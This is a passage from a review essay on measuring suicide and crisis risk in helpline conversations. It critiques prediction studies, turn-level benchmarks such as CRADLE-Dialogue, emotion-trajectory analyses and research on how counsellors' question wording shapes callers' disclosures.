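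The difference between the model and the scale could easily be due to chance. Song and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of 71.0% to 71.3% for the model's F1, which is far too narrow for a test on 310 people. With 155 positive cases, the uncertainty in recall alone is nearly six percentage points in either direction. The model also did not work independently of the operators. It used the first 30 minutes of each call, when operators normally ask the scale's questions, so it probably had many of the same answers.

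Chen and colleagues used transcripts as well as recordings. To protect privacy, a small language model summarised each transcript on the hospital's own computers. GPT-4 then predicted from the summary whether the caller would attempt suicide. The study included 1,284 callers, but the test set had only 46, of whom 20 later engaged in suicidal acts. GPT-4 had an F1 score of 0.75 after seeing six example cases, and 0.76 when the researchers averaged its rating with the operators' scale. The scale alone had an F1 score of 0.49.

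The language model's apparent advantage is large but uncertain, because the intervals are very wide, at 0.59 to 0.87 for GPT-4 and 0.29 to 0.67 for the scale. The published percentages for the scale also fit a group of 37 callers, 15 of them with later acts, so Chen and colleagues probably did not score the scale and GPT-4 on the same people. The scale's F1 was 20 points higher, at 0.69, in the other study of callers to the same hotline in the same years, so its lower score here reflects the small test set more than the scale itself.

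Without the six examples, GPT-4 flagged 9 of the 20 callers who later engaged in suicidal acts and raised one false alarm. With them, it flagged 18 and raised ten false alarms. The examples seem to have made it more likely to flag callers in general, which is useful if missed callers are the main concern. GPT-4 is now several generations old, and a newer model might do better, but the rate of suicidal acts would still be low.

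Another problem with using later acts as the label is that they are counted over 12 months, and an attempt in the eleventh month may have little to do with how the caller felt when she rang. Song and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and want to predict risk over specific periods.

### Should anyone use risk categories?

Official advice in England is against using risk categories for prediction. NICE, which writes guidelines for the health service, published its current guideline on self-harm in 2022. According to the University of Manchester's *Clinical guidelines on risk assessment*, clinicians should not use risk tools and scales to predict suicide or repeat self-harm, or to decide whom to treat or discharge. They should focus instead on the person's needs and how to keep them safe, immediately and in the long term. In 2025, NHS England extended the advice to all mental health practitioners.

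Seyedsalehi and Fazel (2026), in *Clinical guidelines on self-harm and suicide prevention*, object that NICE had too little evidence for such a firm position. Its review included only two studies, which compared how well different kinds of clinician predicted repeat self-harm. Neither tested whether using a tool helps or harms patients. The committee relied mainly on its own experience and worried that services would use low scores to justify refusing care. Seyedsalehi and Fazel reply that clinicians may also refuse care without a tool, and that nobody has shown whether refusals are more common with or without one.

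Fazel helped to develop a family of risk tools, so he has a stake in the question. But he and Seyedsalehi oppose using tools before researchers have validated them on new patients and measured their effects. They prefer the position of the US Departments of Veterans Affairs and Defense, which support screening with validated questionnaires but say the effects of prediction models are unknown. A randomised trial is testing one such model in three US health systems.

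The critics are right that NICE's evidence was thin. But thin evidence is also a good reason not to use a score to decide who gets help, and the two sides disagree less on this than they seem to. NICE's advice is about forecasting, so a helpline can follow it and still ask whether a caller is in danger now.

### Adding key phrases to the categories

A category can also be too coarse to convey what the crisis is about. *Keyphrase Generative Representation of Youth Crisis Conversations Beyond Static Taxonomies* (Badawi, Aitken and colleagues, 2026) uses 703,975 text conversations from Kids Help Phone, a Canadian helpline for young people. After each conversation, the helpline's responder picks one or more labels from a list of 19 issues. The researchers expanded the list to 39 and supplemented the labels with up to five short key phrases per conversation, written by Llama 3, a language model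 that the helpline can run on its own computers.

The phrases included subjects that even the longer list had no label for, such as forced marriage, immigration problems, religious trauma and the burden of caring for a relative. These can greatly affect what a counsellor does. Two teenagers may both have the label "suicide", but if one is afraid of a forced marriage and the other is exhausted from looking after a parent, they need different safety plans.

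Three trained responders reviewed each of 129 conversations and judged 81% of the phrases accurate. In 75% of ratings, they agreed that the phrases were useful for understanding the conversations, compared with 61% for the longer list of labels. They rated the phrases only slightly higher for capturing subtle details (56% against 53%), so the phrases seem to recover missing topics more than missing nuance.

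The phrases are also harder to count. When the researchers matched them to the helpline's original 19 labels, the best F1 was 0.49, compared with 0.71 for an earlier program designed to assign those labels.

The study also shows how much a score can depend on the way researchers combine several people's judgements. Each expert chose and ranked up to five of the 39 labels for a conversation, and Llama 3 chose labels for the same conversations. With the same answers, the model's recall was 0.40 if a label counted as correct whenever any expert had chosen it, and 0.67 if it counted only when all three experts had put it among their top two.

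### Why helplines still need labels

Badawi and colleagues keep the labels because a helpline needs them to audit its triage and to compare one period with another. A manager can tell whether more young people are mentioning self-harm than last year only if responders used the same category in both years. Researchers comparing two models also need an agreed answer for each item to tell which model did better.

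Triage also requires yes-or-no decisions, even when the evidence is uncertain. A supervisor has to decide whether to join a call, and a 988 counsellor has to decide whether a caller is at imminent risk. A free-text summary can inform these decisions but can't replace them.

Much of the information loss from a yes-or-no label is avoidable. A helpline could record separately whether the caller has suicidal thoughts now, whether the counsellor thinks she needs urgent help, and whether she later attempts suicide, with a time for each. Software could also give a score instead of a yes or no, so that the helpline can choose its own threshold.

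The right threshold depends on what happens after an alarm. With a precision of 0.10, a supervisor would review about ten finished calls to find one high-risk caller, which a helpline might well accept. If each alarm instead sent emergency services to the caller's home, nine out of ten visits at the same precision would be to people who were not at high risk.

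## When risk appears in a conversation

Software that sorts finished calls only has to identify the ones that involve risk. If a helpline wants a supervisor to join while the caller is still on the line, the software also has to detect the risk in time. A benchmark with a single label for each call cannot test that timing.

### What timing covers

The claim that crisis conversations have structure in time covers several things:

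| Aspect | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Onset | The first turn that would worry a trained listener | A caller mentions in passing that nobody would miss her |
| Order | The same statements can mean something else in a different sequence | She says she feels calmer before she mentions a plan, or after she has agreed to put it aside |
| Escalation | Danger rises during the contact | Vague hopelessness becomes an intention to act tonight |
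| Recovery | Danger falls during the contact | She helps to write a safety plan and means to use it |
| Past or present | Whether the danger exists now | She describes an attempt ten years ago, or thoughts she is having tonight |

Whether a danger is past or present is separate from when the caller mentions it. She may bring up an old suicide attempt in the first minute of the call and the suicidal thoughts she is having tonight in the thirtieth.

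Risk also changes in the hours or weeks between contacts, and some people ring a helpline many times. Labelling each turn can capture these changes only if researchers can link conversations from the same person. PsyCrisisBench keeps only each caller's first call, and the datasets described below treat every conversation separately.

Counting turns also leaves out response times, which can't be recovered from a transcript without timestamps. *Hanging in the Balance* (2025) describes a program that looks for pivotal moments in crisis counselling, when the likely outcome depends heavily on what someone says next. Counsellors took significantly longer to reply at these moments, and the conversation was more likely to change course. In *Applying Natural Language Processing to Understand Disengagement In Text-Based Crisis Interventions* (2026), Rodriguez-Brazzarola, Tripodi and colleagues studied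 Crisis Text Line, a US text-message helpline. They found that slow response times and short messages from the texter helped predict who would drop out.

### How CRADLE-Dialogue works

*Expert-Level Crisis Detection in Mental Health Conversations* (Byun, Lott and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can find the turn at which a crisis emerges. Its benchmark, CRADLE-Dialogue, has 600 English conversations with 8,975 turns in total, about 15 each. GPT-5 wrote the conversations from the Reddit posts in CRADLE Bench, the group's earlier benchmark. Each conversation is between a "User" and a "Listener" in one of seven settings, which include a therapy session, a doctor's appointment, a talk with a friend and an online forum, but not a helpline.

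The benchmark gives each crisis at most one Alert and one Confirm. An Alert marks the earliest turn that hints at a crisis without making clear what kind, so it names no crisis type. A Confirm marks the earliest turn in which a specific crisis becomes explicit. For example, if a user doubts that she can make it any more, that turn gets an Alert. If she then says that she plans to end her life tonight, that turn gets a Confirm for active suicidal ideation. Both labels also record whether the crisis is ongoing or past.

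Two of four mental health professionals independently labelled each conversation. Their labels matched exactly in 323 of the 600. In the other 277, a third expert labelled the disputed turns without seeing the earlier labels, and the majority view settled 132 of these conversations. A senior psychologist decided the remaining 145, so nearly a quarter of all the conversations have labels that depended on one person's judgement.

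The final set has 237 Alerts and 476 Confirms, and 160 conversations have neither. Of the 417 conversations with a Confirm, 214 have no Alert. In about half of them, the clinicians marked no hint before the crisis came out, and even a perfect model could not have given early warning.

The model must label each user turn before it receives the next. Its input at each turn is the conversation so far, including its own earlier labels. This is much closer to live use than PsyCrisisBench, which gives the model the whole transcript before it answers.

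### Finding the crisis and finding the turn

Byun and colleagues score the same answers in two ways. Dialogue-level scoring counts a label as correct if it belongs anywhere in the conversation, while turn-level scoring counts it only if it belongs to that exact turn. The table gives the micro F1, which pools all the labels before calculating the score, and the share of user turns on which the model's answer was entirely correct. The last row is calculated from the label counts.

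| Model | Dialogue-level F1 | Turn-level F1 | Turns entirely correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70.1 | 56.9 | 88.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 68.6 | 53.1 | 88.5% |
| GPT-5.1 | 67.0 | 48.9 | 85.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 63.4 | 43.8 | 86.3% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 61.4 | 33.0 | 70.2% |
| Always "none" | 0 | 0 | at least 84% |

The three commercial models date from late 2025, and *DistressBench* already includes the newer Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-5.6 models. It is also unclear which versions Byun and colleagues ran, because their appendix lists Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro instead. The scores are therefore weak evidence about what current models can do, but the difference between the two kinds of scoring appears in every model tested.

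Claude can be right on almost 89% of turns and still have an F1 of only 57 because most of its right answers are for turns with nothing to find. With 713 labels and 4,527 user turns, at least 3,814 turns (84%) have no label. From the published recall and F1, Claude found about 451 of the 713 labels, missed 262 and added about 423 wrong ones:

F1 = 2 × 451 / (2 × 451 + 262 + 423) = 0.57

Qwen2.5-72B was right on fewer turns than a program that never raises an alarm, because it raised so many false ones.

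The fall from 70.1 to 56.9 overstates how badly Claude judges timing. If a model gives the same label on three turns in a row, turn-level scoring counts at least two of them as false alarms, while dialogue-level scoring merges all three into one. Recall avoids this problem because it doesn't count false alarms. Claude found 77% of the labels somewhere in the right conversation and 63% at the right turn, so it put roughly one label in seven in the right conversation but at the wrong turn. Turn-level scoring treats a label one turn late the same as one ten turns late.

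Alerts were the hardest labels. Claude's F1 was 49 on Alerts for an ongoing crisis but 73 on Confirms for current active suicidal ideation. Models mostly missed the hint. Sometimes they gave a Confirm before the user had made the crisis explicit, which counts as both a missed Alert and a false Confirm. For a helpline, a premature Confirm is much less serious than a missed hint, because a supervisor would still have looked at the conversation at the right moment.

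In one of Byun and colleagues' worked examples, all six models labelled domestic violence as past when the final label was ongoing. The user says they need to report something and regrets not calling the police earlier. When the Listener asks who was involved, the user says that an ex "was abusing me", that they never reported it, and that they are now stuck without paperwork. Byun and colleagues conclude that models rely on verb tense and overlook signs elsewhere in the conversation that the danger continues.

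That may be true, but this example is not very strong evidence for it. The user calls the abuser an ex, and the present difficulty could be the missing paperwork. Still, the benchmark counts recent events as "ongoing", which makes the label more defensible. A counsellor would ask whether the ex can still reach the caller, rather than rely on grammar, because the answer determines whether the caller needs somewhere safe to go tonight.

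### Disclosures at random times

Before GPT-5 wrote each conversation, Byun and colleagues chose at random whether the crisis should become explicit early (turns 1 to 3), in the middle (turns 4 to 6) or late (turn 7 onwards). This is a sensible test design because a model cannot do well by assuming that crises always come out at the start.

On a real call, however, the conversation itself affects when a caller discloses risk. A 988 counsellor normally asks about suicide within about five minutes, and a caller may hold back until she trusts the person asking. CRADLE-Dialogue can therefore test whether a model notices a disclosure wherever it falls, but it cannot measure when real disclosures happen or how often a hint comes first. Half of its explicit crises had no earlier Alert, which may reflect how GPT-5 writes dialogue more than how people talk. Byun and colleagues acknowledge that their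 conversations may lack some features of real ones.

The same problem affects the remedy they propose. They trained Qwen3-32B on 3,058 further conversations with labelled turns, raising its turn-level F1 from 43.8 to 51.3 and its dialogue-level F1 from 63.4 to 68.9. GPT-5 wrote these conversations too, based on Reddit posts, so the model may partly have learned where GPT-5 tends to put a disclosure. Testing the model on real helpline chats would show how much of the gain remains.

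CRADLE-Dialogue also has no labels for severity, escalation or the point at which a user becomes safer, though it does mark the onset of risk and distinguish past risk from present risk.

### How emotions change in real conversations

*EMPATH* (Gong, Huang and colleagues, 2026) examines emotional change in 2,478 Crisis Text Line conversations. All the texters identified as Black or African American, and volunteers had tagged every conversation as about grief, so the results may not apply to other people or problems. A small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, gave each message one of 37 emotion labels, such as "hopeless" or "gratitude". The researchers grouped these labels into negative, neutral and positive.

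Leaving aside brief or neutral openings, about 91% of the conversations began with a negative message from the texter and 71% ended with a positive one. After a negative message, the texter's next message was negative 84% of the time and positive 15%. After a positive message, the next was negative 32% of the time, so someone who sounds hopeful halfway through may be in distress again by the next message.

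An algorithm sorted the conversations into five roughly equal groups according to how the texter's distress changed over time. Some texters improved early, some improved only near the end, and some remained very distressed throughout. The researchers chose the number five, so the groups are convenient descriptions rather than natural types. Even so, the differences between them show why the average course of a conversation is a poor guide to any particular one.

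Gong and colleagues also had three language models write crisis conversations, and these unfolded differently from the real ones. The invented texters moved directly from a negative to a positive message less often than real texters did (10% of the time, compared with 15%). When one model wrote a whole conversation at once, as GPT-5 did for CRADLE-Dialogue, 34% of conversations showed steady improvement from high distress, compared with 19% of the real ones. The comparison is imperfect because some of the invented texters had problems other than grief, and GPT-5 was not one of the three models. Still, it is a good reason to doubt that model-written conversations have realistic timing.

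The emotion labels are less reliable than the percentages suggest. In the main analysis, the labelling model saw up to five earlier messages as context. On a sample that people had labelled, it chose the same one of the 37 emotions only 30% of the time with context and 37% without. It did much better on the three broad groups, matching people's labels 84% of the time without context. The grouping oddly counts self-doubt as positive, because self-doubt shares a label with self-awareness and the dictionary the researchers used rates the word "self" as positive. That label covers about 5% of texters' messages.

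In a preliminary comparison, the model also labelled 64% of conversations as ending positively when it saw earlier messages, but only 38% when it saw each message alone. Gong and colleagues prefer to include context because the resulting sequences of labels are more coherent. This is reasonable, since a reply such as "I guess so" means little by itself. But a model that rereads the same sad messages at each step may be slow to change its label, which would make distress look more persistent than it was.

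*Assessing effective de-escalation of crisis conversations using transformer-based models and trend statistics* (Tripodi, Buda and colleagues, 2025) compared emotional change with how conversations ended. The Crisis Text Line team analysed 83,779 conversations with people at imminent risk of suicide. In 59,400 of them, the texter and counsellor made a safety plan. In the other 24,379, a supervisor decided that emergency services were needed.

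A small model rated each of the texter's messages from 0 (most negative) to 1 (most positive). The researchers then used the Mann-Kendall test, which compares every pair of messages, to look for a trend:

S = (pairs in which the later message is more positive) − (pairs in which it is more negative)

A large positive S means the texter's messages tended to become more positive. Conversations that ended with a safety plan were more likely to have a significant upward trend than those that ended with emergency services. Fewer than 1% had a significant downward trend, and nearly all of these ended with emergency services.

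This links emotional change to a real outcome in a very large sample. But a texter who has just made a safety plan may well thank the counsellor, which raises the last few ratings, so the trend may partly reflect the outcome rather than predict it. Running the test on the first half of each conversation would help separate the two. S also misses some important patterns. It is zero for ratings of 0.6, 0.4, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, the same as for someone whose mood never changed. Tripodi and colleagues have checked the rating model against people's judgements of Reddit messages, but not yet of messages to the helpline.

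### The case for judging trajectories

In *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, Morrin and colleagues (2026) argue that safety tests for chatbots should examine a whole conversation instead of just its end point. They start from reports of people who drifted into delusions or a suicidal crisis over days or weeks of talking to a chatbot. Most tests score a single reply or the last message of a short scripted exchange, so they cannot show when the warning signs first appeared or whether the chatbot's replies made them worse.

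Morrin and colleagues therefore want evaluators to report results turn by turn, including how early a chatbot intervenes and whether it keeps intervening. They also want researchers to check short tests against much longer conversations, since a harmful exchange may run to hundreds of messages. They cite Psychosis-bench, a set of 12-turn scenarios that one of them helped create, as an example of a better test.

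OpenAI tested how GPT-5 handled conversations of up to 40 turns about suicide and self-harm. The August 2025 version gave a smaller share of desirable replies as conversations grew longer, while the October version was more stable. A test that stopped after the first few turns could have missed much of this difference.

A model can also do better as a conversation goes on. In *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk* (2025), the tested model had a 27% chance of acknowledging risk in its first reply to a user who mentioned past suicidal thoughts. The odds of an acknowledgement rose by 62% for roughly every two turns, as users disclosed more signs of risk. Testing only first replies would have underestimated how often this model acknowledged risk over a longer conversation, though a user who stopped after one message would still have received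 the poor first reply.

These results support the third premise of the case against text-only benchmarks, which is that what a test removes can change the conclusions people draw from its scores. But the results are about chatbots and do not apply directly to software that labels calls between two people.

An evaluator who only wants an overall score may not need to score every turn. In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated each exchange between a user and a chatbot without seeing the earlier ones, and the average of these ratings closely tracked the score for the whole conversation. But the average does not show the order in which good and bad replies came, and the individual ratings could not reflect how earlier exchanges changed the meaning of a message.

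The argument is harder to apply to helplines. Calls in PsyCrisisBench last about half an hour, and a drift over several weeks would show only if someone linked a caller's separate calls. Reports of individual tragedies cannot show how common such drift is, which is why Morrin and colleagues call for systematic clinical records. They accept that end-point checks remain essential for acute hazards, but warn that a transcript alone does not reveal a person's mental state, because the patients at highest risk are sometimes those who say the least.

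### Can clinicians agree on the turn?

The reliability of a turn-level score depends on its labels, and clinicians often disagree about where risk begins. In CRADLE-Dialogue, the average kappa was 0.75 for one pair of experts and between 0.51 and 0.54 for the other. On Alerts for an ongoing crisis, it was about 0.6 for the first pair and between 0.30 and 0.43 for the second. In 59 of the 145 conversations that went to the senior psychologist, at least two of the three experts chose the same set of labels but put them on different turns.

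This makes the models' scores look less like failure. Treating one clinician's labels as correct and a colleague's as predictions gives an average F1 across label types of about 0.75 for the first pair of clinicians and 0.52 to 0.55 for the second. Claude scored 0.56 against the final labels on the same kind of average. The comparison is rough because the final labels had been adjudicated and some label types were rare. But a model can hardly be expected to find the exact turn much more reliably than trained clinicians agree on it.

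Psychologists' disagreements about when a conversation becomes unsafe are often small. In *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support* (Areias, Botelho and colleagues, 2026), five psychologists labeled 662 simulated conversations between a chatbot and a person who might harm themselves or others. Agreement, measured with a statistic similar to kappa, was 0.79 on whole conversations and 0.60 on single turns. When more than one psychologist found a conversation unsafe, they chose the same first unsafe turn 61% of the time, were one turn apart 13% of the time, and were further apart 25% of the time.

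Areias and colleagues tested a chatbot safety system belonging to their employer, Sword Health. The system recognised 92% of the unsafe conversations but only 57% of the unsafe turns. Its first warning came later than the psychologists' in 92 conversations and earlier in only five. Some of this delay comes from the scoring rule, which counted a turn as unsafe if even one psychologist flagged it. Whoever noticed risk first therefore set the standard, and a psychologist working alone would often have looked late too.

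*DistressBench* had a much worse result when three clinicians rated 492 chatbot replies for safety and fitness to send. Their agreement was barely above chance, with a kappa of about 0.03 for safety and 0.05 for fitness to send. The researchers withdrew the ratings and made no claim about whether replies got worse from turn to turn. When the same clinicians judged final replies against specific written criteria, their kappa was 0.64.

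These clinicians were rating the chatbot's replies, not the user's risk, so their disagreement does not show that people cannot agree on when a caller is in danger. Kappa can also be low when raters give the same answer most of the time. Suppose two clinicians each call 10 of 100 replies unsafe but have only one of these in common. They agree on 82 replies, but chance alone would produce the same agreement (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82), so kappa is zero. Something similar may have happened in *DistressBench*, where models rarely gave harmful replies. Even so, high overall agreement would not make the ratings reliable enough to find the turn at which a chatbot goes wrong, because that requires clinicians to agree on the few bad replies.

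Clinicians may disagree partly because of how the question is worded. If asked whether a reply is "safe", each clinician has to choose a standard, which isn't necessary when the question is whether the reply names a suitable crisis service. On final replies, the *DistressBench* clinicians had a kappa of 0.77 for criteria about crisis resources but only 0.33 for whether the reply had recognised the user's distress. Agreement in CRADLE-Dialogue was similarly better on most explicit disclosures than on early hints.

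Turn labels are still worth having, but requiring an exact match makes little sense. Researchers could accept a label within a turn or two of the clinicians' choice, report separately how late the model was, and separate vague hints from explicit disclosures. A supervisor loses little if an alarm comes one turn late, but an alarm near the end of the call may be no more useful than having software analyze the transcript afterward.

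## How caller and counsellor shape each other's words

Whether a caller discloses something early, late or never depends partly on the counsellor. She is responding to the counsellor, so what she discloses depends on what they have just asked, how they worded it and when they asked.

Many people ring a helpline to talk about suicide and will do so whatever the counsellor asks first. But a caller who is ashamed, unsure, or afraid that someone will send an ambulance might say yes to one question about suicide and no to another on the same night. The label on her transcript then partly reflects how the counsellor asked.

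### How one question invites a yes or a no

Conversation analysts study recordings of real talk turn by turn, including the pauses and overlaps, to find patterns in how people ask, answer and avoid answering. One of the field's most influential early studies was Harvey Sacks's work in the 1960s on calls to a suicide prevention centre, according to *‘Primary care sensitive’ situations that result in an ambulance attendance*.

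In *Making sense of experiences in suicide helpline calls*, Iversen (2021) closely analysed a selection from 900 recorded calls. Call-takers have to treat a caller's suffering as real without agreeing that suicide is the answer to it. Some suggested that the caller was ambivalent about dying, and callers resisted this. Alternatives to suicide became easier to explore when call-takers instead described the caller as having legitimate feelings in a difficult situation, even though both descriptions could be true of the same person.

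Call-takers also have to move from listening to assessing risk. *Sounds like a really scary time for you*, a study of UK helpline calls, examines how they can make this shift with a remark about the caller's feelings, like the one in its title.

The most detailed evidence about the suicide question comes from clinics. For *How do healthcare professionals interview patients to assess suicide risk?* (2017), McCabe, Sterno and colleagues screened video recordings of 319 outpatient appointments with UK psychiatrists. In one appointment, the psychiatrist asks, "Not feeling low?" The patient's reply makes clear that she does feel low. The psychiatrist then asks, "You don't have thoughts of harming yourself?" and she says no.

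The psychiatrist phrases both questions as negative statements that the patient only has to confirm. She has already contradicted the first by telling a story instead of simply saying "yes". To disclose thoughts of self-harm, she would have to contradict the psychiatrist again, on a more shameful subject. Nobody can tell from the recording whether she had such thoughts, but anyone labelling the transcript would have to put "no".

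In another appointment, the psychiatrist asks, "do you become suicidal", and the patient says yes without delay, then adds "sometimes".

Single words can also tilt a question towards a no. "Any", "ever" and "at all" do this because they belong in negative sentences. People say "I don't have any plans" but never "I have any plans". Some clinical guidance recommends asking "Have you had any thoughts about killing yourself?", which is admirably direct but still contains "any".

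The psychiatrists asked about suicidal thoughts 83 times, always with a yes-or-no question. The patients answered as follows:

| Wording | Questions | No | Yes | A story instead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invites a no | 62 | 41 (66%) | 6 (10%) | 15 (24%) |
| Invites a yes | 21 | 9 (43%) | 8 (38%) | 4 (19%) |

The psychiatrist moved on to another topic when a patient said no, but usually pressed for a yes or a no when a patient answered with a story. One patient, crying, said that she would sometimes like it all to stop. The psychiatrist asked twice more, in words that invited a no, and finally got one by changing the question to whether she had ever actually done anything to harm herself.

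Psychiatrists might have asked "You don't have thoughts of harming yourself?" only when they had good reason to expect a no. McCabe and colleagues found no significant link between the wording and separate ratings of the patients' symptoms, but only about 16 patients had high ratings for suicidal thoughts, so the check could easily have missed a link. Habit seems to explain some of the pattern, since 24 of the 35 psychiatrists always invited a no and seven always invited a yes. But the psychiatrists averaged just over two questions each, so "always" may mean once or twice. About nine in ten of the patients had schizophrenia, and helpline callers may respond differently.

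A later study found a larger difference among people closer to a crisis. For *Asking about self-harm during risk assessment in psychosocial assessments*, McCabe, Bergen and colleagues (2023) filmed 46 assessments in an English emergency department. Every patient had come in because of suicidal thoughts or self-harm. Patients disclosed thoughts or plans of self-harm after 2 of 26 questions that invited a no, and after 12 of 20 that invited a yes. Given why these patients were there, more of those asked the first kind of question probably had something to disclose. Clinicians seldom asked open questions, but patients gave longer answers to them and often described conflicting thoughts.

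The timing of questions also mattered. Towards the end of an assessment, some clinicians asked whether the patient would harm themselves if they went home now. A patient who has waited for hours and wants to leave knows that saying no will get them out. A caller who fears an unwanted ambulance has a similar reason to say no.

None of these clinicians chose their wording at random, so the studies cannot prove that the wording caused the answers. Both papers cite a randomised trial that comes closer to showing that wording affects answers, although it concerned ordinary medical complaints. In that trial, doctors who asked whether patients had "some" other concerns were significantly more likely to bring out those concerns than doctors who asked whether they had "any".

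Saying very little also affects what comes next. *Morality and emotion in therapy clients’ accounts for suicidality* (2024) analyses four first sessions at an Australian clinic in which clients described a past suicide attempt. The clients paused after describing how other people had mistreated them, apparently expecting a response. The psychologists did little more than signal them to continue, and later asked how the events had affected them. Four sessions are too few to show how often this happens.

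### Counsellor behaviour and how calls end

Mishara and colleagues silently monitored 2,611 calls to 14 US crisis centres, listening live and rating the calls without taking part. For 1,431 crisis calls, they examined how the helper's behaviour related to changes in the caller during the call. Calls tended to go better when helpers showed empathy and respect, kept good contact and worked with the caller on solving the problem. Active listening, which many centres emphasise, was not significantly related to the outcome.

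According to the summary in *Establishing Standards for the Assessment of Suicide Risk Among Callers* (Joiner, Kalafat and colleagues, 2007), 48.7% of callers were less helpless and 40% were more hopeful by the end of their calls. But helpers never asked 723 of the 1,431 callers about suicide. In 159 calls, helpers knew that the caller was considering suicide and had chosen a means, but in only 30 of those calls did they ask whether an attempt was already under way.

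When counsellors don't ask about suicide, callers who are having suicidal thoughts can be classed as not suicidal. A companion study, *An evaluation of crisis hotline outcomes. Part 1* (2007), followed up 801 callers whom eight centres had classed as in crisis but not suicidal. Joiner and colleagues report that 52 of them (6.5%) said at follow-up that they had been having suicidal thoughts when they rang, and 27 of those said they had told the crisis worker. The centres had not assessed the risk of any of the 52.

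A benchmark built from those calls and the centres' records would label all 52 as "not suicidal" and count a false alarm if a model flagged one of them. Some callers may have misremembered how they felt up to three weeks earlier, and half of the callers did not take part in the follow-up, so the true share could be higher or lower. The calls also predate the risk assessment standards that the national network introduced in 2007, partly because of these findings, so counsellors probably ask more often now.

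The evidence that helplines work is weaker than these results suggest. *Can Outcomes of a Chat-Based Suicide Prevention Helpline Be Improved* reports that most studies have relied only on observers' ratings, many of them unvalidated. It also cites a result from Mishara's group, in which suicidal urgency fell for 16% of users, did not change for 76% and seemed to worsen for 8%.

Callers themselves are more positive. In *National Suicide Prevention Lifeline Now 988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline* (2025), nearly 98% of suicidal callers said the call had helped, and 88.1% said it had stopped them from killing themselves. Callers were much more likely to find the call effective if they thought the counsellor had connected with them, worked on the problem with them and attended to their safety. But the same callers rated both the counsellor and the call, so those who felt better afterwards may have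 remembered the counsellor more kindly.

Text counselling makes larger studies possible because the service keeps every word. *Large-scale Analysis of Counseling Conversations* (Althoff, Clark and Leskovec, 2016) analysed 80,885 conversations by 408 counsellors at a text-message crisis service. Afterwards, the service asked texters whether they felt better, the same or worse, and 19.2% replied. Among the 113 counsellors with enough rated conversations, the researchers compared the 40 most successful with the 40 least successful. Texters said they felt better after 66% to 86% of each counsellor's rated conversations in the first group, and after 42% to 59% in the second.

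Some of that gap is luck, because a counsellor needed only 16 rated conversations to qualify. With so few, a counsellor with a true success rate of 60% would score below 48% or above 72% about a third of the time. But easier cases probably don't explain the whole gap, since the two groups took on similar problems and chose conversations from the queue in much the same way.

Althoff and colleagues made the most useful comparison for the interpersonal claim. They identified the first long message in which each texter explained the problem, grouped messages with very similar wording, and looked at what the two groups of counsellors wrote next.

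| After a similar opening | More successful | Less successful |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the counsellor's reply, in words or word-like units | 15.8 | 11.8 |
| Replies that check understanding ("that sounds like...") | 12.6% | 4.1% |
| Replies that ask about suicide | 13.5% | 10.3% |
| Replies that thank the texter | 6.3% | 2.4% |
| Length of the texter's next message | 20.4 | 18.8 |

So people who wrote almost the same thing got different replies, and then wrote slightly different amounts in their next messages. But the texters who reached the more successful counsellors had already written slightly longer openings (12.1 against 10.7), which could explain some or all of that difference. The more successful counsellors also used fewer stock replies, although they asked more of the questions their training recommends.

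Texters also took up the subjects counsellors raised. If a counsellor's message mentioned the future, other people or something positive, the texter was about 4% to 5% more likely to do the same in the next message. The effect of any one message is small, but the average conversation had about 43 messages. Texters who wrote more about the future were more likely to feel better afterwards.

Counsellors respond to texters too, so cause and effect are hard to separate. A program that used only the counsellor's messages from the first 80% of a conversation predicted whether the texter would feel better with an AUC of 0.65 (0.5 is chance). Adding the texter's messages raised it to 0.71. A counsellor's words may predict a good ending because they helped, or because the counsellor had noticed that the texter was already improving.

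Findings from one service also don't always hold in another. *What Makes Digital Support Effective?*, a study of online peer support, found that reflecting back what a person had said was linked to improvement in depression, while giving information was linked to worse symptoms. Reflecting is a central part of active listening, which had no significant effect in Mishara's crisis calls.

### Moments when the next reply matters most

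*Hanging in the Balance*, a study of pivotal moments in Crisis Text Line conversations, offers a way to estimate how much depends on the counsellor's next message. It borrows from research on suspense, in which a chess position is suspenseful if white's chances of winning vary greatly with the next move. Similarly, a moment in a conversation is pivotal if the likely outcome varies greatly with what is said next.

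The outcome in this study is whether the texter abandons the conversation before it is over. Each time the texter sends a message, the program does three things:

1. A language model, trained on 10,000 of the service's conversations, writes ten replies that a counsellor might plausibly send.
2. A second model estimates, for each reply, the probability that the texter will eventually drop out.
3. The program calculates the variance of the ten probabilities.

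As a formula, the pivotal score at message k is:

PIV_k = Var [ P(texter drops out | conversation up to k, possible next reply) ]

With invented probabilities, and four possible replies instead of ten:

| | Moment A | Moment B | Moment C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reply 1 | 0.20 | 0.48 | 0.88 |
| Reply 2 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Reply 3 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Reply 4 | 0.80 | 0.52 | 0.92 |
| Average | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
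| PIV | 0.065 | 0.0002 | 0.0002 |

At moment A, for example, the variance is (0.3² + 0.2² + 0.2² + 0.3²) / 4 = 0.065. A program that reported only the average risk would treat A and B alike, although the counsellor can make a large difference at A and almost none at B. At C, the texter will probably leave no matter what the counsellor writes.

The score therefore doesn't measure how serious a crisis is. In the study's examples, "I don't know what to do right now" was highly pivotal, while "I've been planning to do this for at least a week" was not, though a counsellor who reads the second message has to ask about it at once. The score could help a supervisor choose where to give advice, but using it to judge urgency would be dangerous.

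The main analysis covered 1,000 conversations, half in which the texter dropped out and half in which the texter stayed to the end and rated the counsellor as helpful. Counsellors took an average of 102 seconds to reply at the most pivotal tenth of moments and 94.5 seconds at the least pivotal tenth. Their replies were about equally long, so extra typing does not explain the delay, though a longer or more complicated message from the texter might. Response times did not differ significantly when moments were ranked by a simpler score based on how much the possible replies differed in meaning. This makes sense, because a question like "What is your name?" has many possible answers that don't affect the outcome.

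The researchers also measured how much the texter's predicted risk of dropping out changed from before the counsellor's real reply to after the texter had answered it. The change was much larger after pivotal moments. The more pivotal the moment, the more the risk fell in conversations that ended well, whereas it rose in those the texter abandoned.

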